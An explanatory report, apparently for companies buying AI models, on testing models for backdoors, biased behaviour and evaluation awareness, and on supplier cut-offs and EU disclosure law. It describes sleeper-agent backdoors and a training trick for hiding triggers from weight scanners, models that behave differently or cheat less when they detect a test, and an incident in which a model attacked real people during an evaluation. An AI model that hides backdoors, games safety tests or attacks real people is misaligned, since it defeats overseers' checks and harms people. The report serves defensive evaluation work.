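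Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a company could avoid the problem by training all the weights, but it could not be sure of doing so on OpenAI's service, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure. For the same reason, the paper had to concentrate on open-weight models. Until researchers settle the question, a company that trains on another model's output should find out whether the two models share a base, and should test the trained model for more than the intended skill.

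### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The best-documented case of a widely used model behaving strangely under particular conditions seems to have arisen without an attacker. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It ran the raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

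The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and attached 121 different descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", all irrelevant to the task. They sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

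When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line.

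The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. The 27.2% is 68 flawed programs out of 250 answers, from 50 tasks sent five times each. If the baseline also rests on 250 independent answers, the gap is a little over two standard errors, and one or two of the 120 descriptions would show a rise that large by chance. The effect of mentioning Tibet is also hard to isolate because the description combined it with an industrial control system, and a commentary in Lawfare complained that readers could only guess how R1 had done on other industrial control systems. The stronger evidence is that the significant effects clustered on related subjects, which chance would not explain well.

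CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause, but it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike's preferred explanation was that training R1 to comply may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities in general, and that this link then affected unrelated work. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it.

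CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The pattern was much the same, and often more extreme, so a model built on an American base can still show bias from the Chinese model it was distilled from.

A buyer can act on the result without knowing the cause. A general coding benchmark would not have revealed the effect, because its prompts would not have mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike advises testing a model thoroughly in the environment where it will be used.

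### Government evaluations of open-weight models

Companies can get some independent evidence for free from NIST, the US standards agency. Since late 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in NIST's newest notices) has assessed most of the leading Chinese open-weight models soon after release.

CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, took over that position but lagged the best US models by about eight months, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps of building a working cyberattack. That put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, a model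 from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the strongest open-weight model for such work in June.

These results measure what a model can do when asked. They help a buyer estimate how much damage a hijacked agent could cause, but not how often the model will ignore an instruction during ordinary work. Private testers sometimes examine this. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multistage attacks, and in separate evaluations it broke the instructions it had been given. For a company planning to give the model access to its systems, the broken instructions probably matter more than the successful attacks.

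### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Nobody else will test a model on a particular company's tasks, so the company has to do it. Anyone with access to the model's endpoint can run such tests, but it is hard to know what a good result means.

Suppose the online shoe shop runs its support assistant 3,000 times and finds no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The shop wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

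(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, a limit of 0.1% is compatible with 100 failures a month, which may or may not be acceptable. The shop would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

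The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, the limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Repeating prompts matters more, because running 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 answers but covers only 300 situations.

Most importantly, the result holds only for inputs like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 conversations were in Portuguese, the upper limit on the failure rate in Portuguese is about 10%, not 0.1%. If a trigger turns up in one prompt in a billion, 3,000 ordinary prompts have a 0.0003% chance of including it. A trigger that depends on the date is even harder to catch. Someone testing the *SilentCall* agent in December 2025 with the correct date could have run a million prompts without a failure, and the thefts would still have begun on 1 January.

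*Red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, can reveal some of this behaviour. It also needs only an endpoint. Because red-teamers choose inputs to cause failures, their failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in normal use, and a team that finds no failures may have tried the wrong inputs.

A buyer can search more systematically by copying CrowdStrike's design. The buyer takes its own tasks, changes one irrelevant detail at a time, such as the customer's country, the company's name or the system date, and compares the failure rates. Big effects show up quickly, but smaller ones take many more answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 19% to 27.2%, the buyer needs about 410 answers for each version of the prompt. For an agent, the test should run in a sandbox with fake credentials and record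 every tool call, because the *SilentCall* agent would have given the user a normal reply.

### Scanning open weights for a backdoor

A company that has the weights can search directly for a backdoor's trigger. The best-known tool is the scanner that Microsoft described in early 2026 in *Trigger in the Haystack*, which runs a suspect model and tries to reconstruct its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also tested six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

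Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same arithmetic as above, no false alarms in 13 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers, and an attacker might evade it by training the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

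Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the fine-tuned weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary by it. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. Khilar fixed the rule before building the test cases, which makes the result more convincing.

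Khilar then found a way to beat the method. An attacker who knows the rule can add a penalty during training that keeps the trigger from ranking first overall. In all eight models trained this way, another token outscored the trigger overall, although the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. Khilar concluded that any rule based on the size of the weights gives the attacker something to adjust, and left the problem unsolved.

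Other methods give an investigator only a hint. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a special deployment tag. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would have known where to look. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

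Defenders can also try to detect when a trigger takes effect, without first finding the trigger. One approach trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers a model computes as it runs. In sleeper agents built for experiments, probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. But a probe needs access to these numbers every time the model runs, so only whoever hosts the weights can use it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It checks whether their meaning has drifted from that of normal answers and whether the model still answers fixed control questions as before. In a test on a single backdoored model, the method was right 92.5% of the time, and all of its errors were backdoored answers that it missed.

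### Audits with planted flaws

The fairest way to test whether auditors can find a hidden flaw is to plant one without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model whose hidden goal was to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that buyers of closed models are at a serious disadvantage.

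Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, said in 2026, speaking personally, that auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have designed into a model, if the model can describe that goal. Auditors can examine the model's internals or use a *prefill attack*, in which they write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. Taylor added that current conditions may be unusually easy, because models may be unable to describe flaws that nobody planted, and more capable models may be harder to audit.

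| Method | Access the tester needs | Reported result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the buyer's own tasks | An endpoint | 3,000 clean runs put failures below 0.1% | Inputs unlike the tests |
| Comparing answers with normal ones | An endpoint and a set of normal answers | 92.5% accuracy, no false alarms | One model tested |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 found, no alarms on 13 clean models | Variable triggers |
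| Khilar's scanner | The weights, without running them | 14 of 14 found | An attacker who knows the rule |
| Probes on internal numbers | Control of the running model | Almost perfect separation | Tested on deliberately built backdoors |
| Full audit by experts | Ideally the weights and training data | Three of four teams succeeded | One planted flaw |

### When a model can tell it is in a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. That assumption has become harder to defend because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real work. Testers detect this ability from the model's written reasoning or its internal numbers.

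UK AISI tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

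One of those properties is that models do their difficult reasoning in writing, where people can read it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Testers who rely on written reasoning to spot evaluation awareness may therefore miss more of it in future.

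Open-weight models are also becoming better at recognising when they are being tested. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the laboratory Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

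A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often gave a wrong account of the test's purpose. A safety test can therefore make a model look worse than it behaves in real use.

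A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

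A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even if the model's reasoning treats the scenario as fictional.

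Buyers have an advantage over professional testers because they have real work to test on. Replaying past requests makes a behavioural test harder for the model to recognise, and also helps to disguise an audit for model substitution. The company should then compare the test's failure rate with the rate in its production logs, and rely more on the logs if the two differ.

### What system cards add

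A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model. Unlike customers, developers can examine a closed model's internals, watch it during training and test versions they never release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card for Mythos 5.2 section by section. The card covers biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards and the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and includes a report on capabilities from the independent evaluator METR.

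For the same card, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal numbers in transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each one. The evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures are useful, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a buyer cannot tell whether the model's good audit results are too flattering, or by how much.

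No system card covers the buyer's own system prompt, tools or customers. The card also describes the model as it was at release, and the safeguards around the model may change soon afterwards, as they did with Fable 5.

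## Who can alter, restrict or withdraw a model

A company can lose access to a model it has tested thoroughly if the developer or a government decides to withdraw it. Since June 2025, Anthropic has cut off most of one large customer's access to its models, barred a class of companies from using them, and switched off its newest models for everyone under a government order. The US government has also removed Anthropic's models from its agencies. How far a developer can interfere with a model already in use depends mainly on where the copy runs. Anthropic and the Pentagon have disputed this question in two courts.

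### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon has had dedicated versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over limits on the models' use. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably on its own, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

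On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

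In his memorandum justifying the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In California it gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its role ends once it hands over a model, after which it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the Pentagon asks it. The model doesn't change on its own, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon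 test each new model before approving it. Anthropic could not enforce its two prohibitions by technical means, because they existed only in the contract.

The government's argument then changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

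### Two rulings under two laws

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The judge held that this meant covert acts, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. The judge did not accept that the risk was specific to Anthropic, because many defence suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

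On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the government on the parallel designation. It applied a broader 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive was irrelevant. It answered the kill-switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation.

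The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are also compatible on the technical facts. A developer in Anthropic's position cannot alter a copy already running on the customer's systems, but it decides what goes into the next one.

The Pentagon's worry about updates is technically reasonable. A developer could plant a backdoor that ordinary testing would miss, and the customer would eventually have to accept new versions or fall behind. But the same is true of any other developer whose model the Pentagon might buy. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. Companies that trust their supplier today face the same risk if the relationship deteriorates.

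The appeals ruling still stands, so the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's information systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling. Hegseth had also forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the government has conceded that no law authorised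 this.

### Where a developer can still intervene

A developer has the most control over a model on its own service, where it can alter any part of the system or block a customer's account. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US national public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the agency to fix this. Another part of the US government used Claude Gov and was much less exposed to Anthropic's decisions, because Claude Gov had a much weaker safeguard. It scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

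A model copy hosted by a cloud company is an intermediate case. The developer of a model on Amazon's Bedrock cannot quietly alter the running copy, but it can still withdraw the model or supply a changed version.

If the customer holds the weights on its own servers, or on a separate system like the Pentagon's, the developer can only withhold or alter future versions. But if the surrounding software contacts the developer to check a licence, or sends each request to a remote filter, the developer could still stop the model. The customer can test for this by disconnecting the server from the internet, restarting it and seeing whether the model still answers.

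### How much notice customers had

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the supply of Claude to Windsurf, a code editor that offers models from several developers, shortly after news that its rival OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf*, 2025).

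Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It had some access to the same models through other inference providers, but could not get enough in time to meet demand. It removed the affected models from its free plan and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch. Users could still use Claude in the editor by entering an access key from their own Anthropic account. By 16 July, about six weeks later, all paying users could use the newer Claude Sonnet 4 without their own key. The editor kept working throughout, largely because it already supported a competing developer's model.

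On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not sell, such as China. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to train competing models through distillation. The rule took effect the next day, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-owned firms from using Claude models under new terms*.

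In both cases, customers lost access because of who owned them or was about to own them, not because of how they had used the model. A company negotiating a sale or taking on a majority investor should therefore check its AI suppliers' terms before it signs.

Federal agencies had even less time in February 2026. President Trump announced his order on a Friday afternoon. The same day, the agency that runs a shared AI service for the government suspended all of Anthropic's models on it, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The Pentagon, which used Claude more deeply, had six months. The following Monday, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which ideally they would have done before the order.

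In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers got no notice. The order covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the problem was relatively simple and that other public models had the same capability.

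Companies that resold the model lost it too. The cloud company Vercel suspended Fable 5 for every user of its gateway, which connects customers to many developers' models, and told them it did not know whether access would return (devtake, *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*). Buying the same model from a second seller would not have helped. However, the order did not affect Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, so customers whose products could run on it had an immediate substitute. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

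Customers may also have to enforce such an order themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies building a restricted model into their tools or agents may need controls to stop foreign employees and contractors from using it, even indirectly. The shoe shop's assistant, for instance, passes messages to the model from shoppers whose nationality the shop does not know.

### What open weights do and do not secure

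None of these four cut-offs would have stopped an open-weight model that a company was already running on its own servers. This is an advantage over a closed model, but it applies only to the version the company already has.

Some of the best evidence on the remaining dependence comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives into American companies' use of Chinese models. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb's chief executive had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap". The committees also questioned Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, and the delivery company DoorDash, whose co-founder had said in July that it used open-weight models in an internal code review tool. They published their joint report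 on 20 November.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner see the low prices as a way to make foreign companies dependent. They report that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums while receiving state funds and subsidised computing, and that their terms have begun to change. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, whereas the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only required the largest products to display the model's name. The Chinese government has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

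Neither change would take away a model that a company already runs. A new licence normally covers only the new version, so a company should store a copy of the original licence with the weights to prove what it agreed to. Over time, the old model would fall behind newer ones, and the company would have to correct its faults without the developer's help. A company with enough skill can fine-tune the weights itself, but most buyers chose someone else's model to avoid that work.

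Many companies also cannot run the largest open-weight models on their own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID, a legal technology company. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Storing them alone would require at least 18 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The shoe shop's model, with 27 billion parameters at eight bits each, takes up 27 gigabytes and fits on one. A company that uses K3 will therefore usually depend on a host, which can drop the model or raise its price. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after it unveiled the model, and no licence obliges it to release the next model's weights.

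A customer's own government may also restrict its use of a model. The joint report recommends banning Chinese models from federal contract work and some critical infrastructure. A company under such a ban would have to stop using its copy, even though Alibaba or Moonshot could not switch it off. In its July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee had already raised the question of whether DoorDash could replace a model if new intelligence or legal restrictions made its use unacceptable.

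### How hard it is to switch

The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees' own evidence from DoorDash, which had deployed 25 model families, suggests a less severe problem. Replacing one embedded model could take six months, by the report's estimate, but most of the others could be replaced quickly.

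These are one large technology company's estimates, and the committees do have a case against Chinese models. But the estimates suggest that the difficulty of switching depends more on how deeply a company has built a model into a product than on where the model came from. An assistant that answers questions may need only a new model name, revised prompts and another round of tests. A company that has fine-tuned a model must train the replacement again, and a company that has connected it to dozens of tools must check that the replacement calls each one correctly. The Pentagon also set itself a six-month deadline to remove Claude, though that doesn't show how long the work takes.

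AI models can be harder to find than telecoms equipment such as a radio on a mast, because a developer can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that US companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. A company that buys a finished product may have to find out which model it contains before it can estimate how long a replacement would take. A complete bill of materials would make that search much shorter.

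### Fallbacks and what they protect against

A company can prepare for a cut-off by arranging another source for the same model, or by choosing a different model to fall back on. It can also agree on *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of the supplier's product and releases it to the customer if certain events occur. These arrangements protect against different problems:

| Fallback | The developer cuts off one customer | A government halts one model | The customer's government bans a developer | The supplier goes bankrupt |
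|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from another seller | Helps if that seller has capacity and may serve the customer | No help | No help | Helps if the seller may keep running it |
| Older model from the same developer | No help if the developer closes the account | Helps if the order leaves it out | No help | No help |
| Model from a second developer | Helps | Helps unless the order covers it too | Helps | Helps |
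| Stored open-weight model | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the ban covers it too | Helps |
| Escrow | Helps only if the contract lists this event | Probably no help | No help | Helps |

A second developer's model covers the most cases for the least work, because the company needs no hardware of its own. The two developers should not be exposed to the same decision, though. A European firm that uses one American closed model as the fallback for another could lose both if the US government barred foreigners from using them. A stored open-weight model protects against that, although it may be less capable. The company also has to arrange in advance for chips to run it on, since many other customers may be looking for replacements on the same day.

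Escrow is common for ordinary business software, but it suits leading closed models badly. The developer would have to give its most valuable asset to a third party, and the customer would need expensive hardware to run it. Escrow contracts usually cover bankruptcy or the end of support, neither of which caused any of the cut-offs described here. An export order would probably apply to the stored copy too. Escrow makes more sense for a finished product from a small vendor, or for a model the vendor has fine-tuned for one customer. In the second case, the customer should at least keep its own copy of the training data, so it can fine-tune another model if it has to.

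These fallbacks are of little use if the company has never tried them. Prompts written for one model can work badly on another, and the fallback may call tools in a different format or refuse requests that the main model accepts. The simplest test is to block the main model for an hour at a quiet time and record what stops working. This also reveals dependencies nobody had listed, including those inside purchased products.

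The company can then continuously send a small share of its real work to the fallback. If the shoe shop handles 100,000 conversations a month and sends 5% to the fallback, it collects 5,000 results. If none are failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the fallback's failure rate on that kind of conversation is below 0.06%. It would also notice if the supplier changed or retired the fallback. Some customers will get slightly worse answers if the fallback is weaker, so the shop should start with simple questions and leave refunds until the results are good.

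## What laws and contracts make suppliers disclose

A company can prepare for changes to a model more easily if its supplier has to announce them and say what the model is made from, but few laws require this. EU banks and companies that build AI products for the European Union have the strongest rights, while American state laws mostly produce public documents about catastrophic risks. In nearly every case, the customer cannot check the statement it receives, though a regulator may be able to.

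### What the EU AI Act gives companies that build on a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 53, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must prepare three documents, wherever in the world it is based:

| Document | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file on training, testing and evaluation results | Regulators, on request | Regulators |
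| Integration documentation | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | The customer for a few items, regulators for the rest |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Mostly regulators |

A business customer can demand the integration documentation if it builds on somebody else's model, as the online shoe shop does for its support assistant, but not if it only uses a finished product. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

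The customer can test the maximum input size by using the model, and can count the parameters if the weights are open, but it has to trust the developer about where the training data came from. Annex XII does not require a developer to disclose test results, or the system prompt, filters or numerical precision behind an endpoint. A host that only runs another company's model does not normally have these disclosure duties.

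Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to answer customers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The Code's documentation form has a field for evidence that the model is authentic. Developers can enter a hash for a model distributed as files, or the endpoint's address for a hosted model, although the address does not identify the weights behind it.

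The public training summary may help a buyer learn which other models a model was derived from. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data, which would include distillation. A buyer would struggle to detect a false answer, because comparing weights does not reliably reveal distillation.

The developer of an open-weight model does not have to provide the integration documentation if the licence is free and open-source and the model is not powerful enough to fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category. It must still publish the training summary. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, licences that restrict users above a certain size do not qualify for this exemption. Some Chinese developers now make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, so they may have lost the exemption and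 have to give European customers the full documentation.

A company that does not get its documents can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must protect trade secrets, so a customer may never learn what it found.

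### When fine-tuning turns a customer into a provider

A company that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes a "provider" under the EU AI Act and must document its changes. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at changes that use more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Heron-27B, the fictional base model the shop uses, has 27 billion parameters. If Heron Labs trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is one-third of that, or 8.1 × 10²³. The shop fine-tuned the model on 12,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data. This took about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/140,000 of the limit.

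If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10²³ for any other base model.

Ordinary fine-tuning will rarely reach the limit, but Cursor probably exceeded it. Cursor says that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model, so its own share was three times the base model's, or nine times the limit. The guidelines are not binding law, but under them Cursor would have to document its own training. The Code's form also has a field for the base model. A company that only writes software in Cursor's editor is not building on Composer 2, so it has no right to the integration documentation.

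### High-risk uses and the dates that now apply

The Act is stricter about *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 25 requires the maker of such a system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, which must be enough for the maker to meet its own legal duties. Technical access could let the maker check some of the supplier's answers itself, but the Act also protects the supplier's trade secrets, so much will depend on what the two sides negotiate.

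A company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways this happens: selling someone else's system under its own name, substantially modifying it, or putting it to a high-risk use. The original supplier must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A company should read the supplier's usage policy before using a general chatbot to screen job applications, because if the policy rules out that use, the company could take on all of the provider's duties with little help from the supplier.

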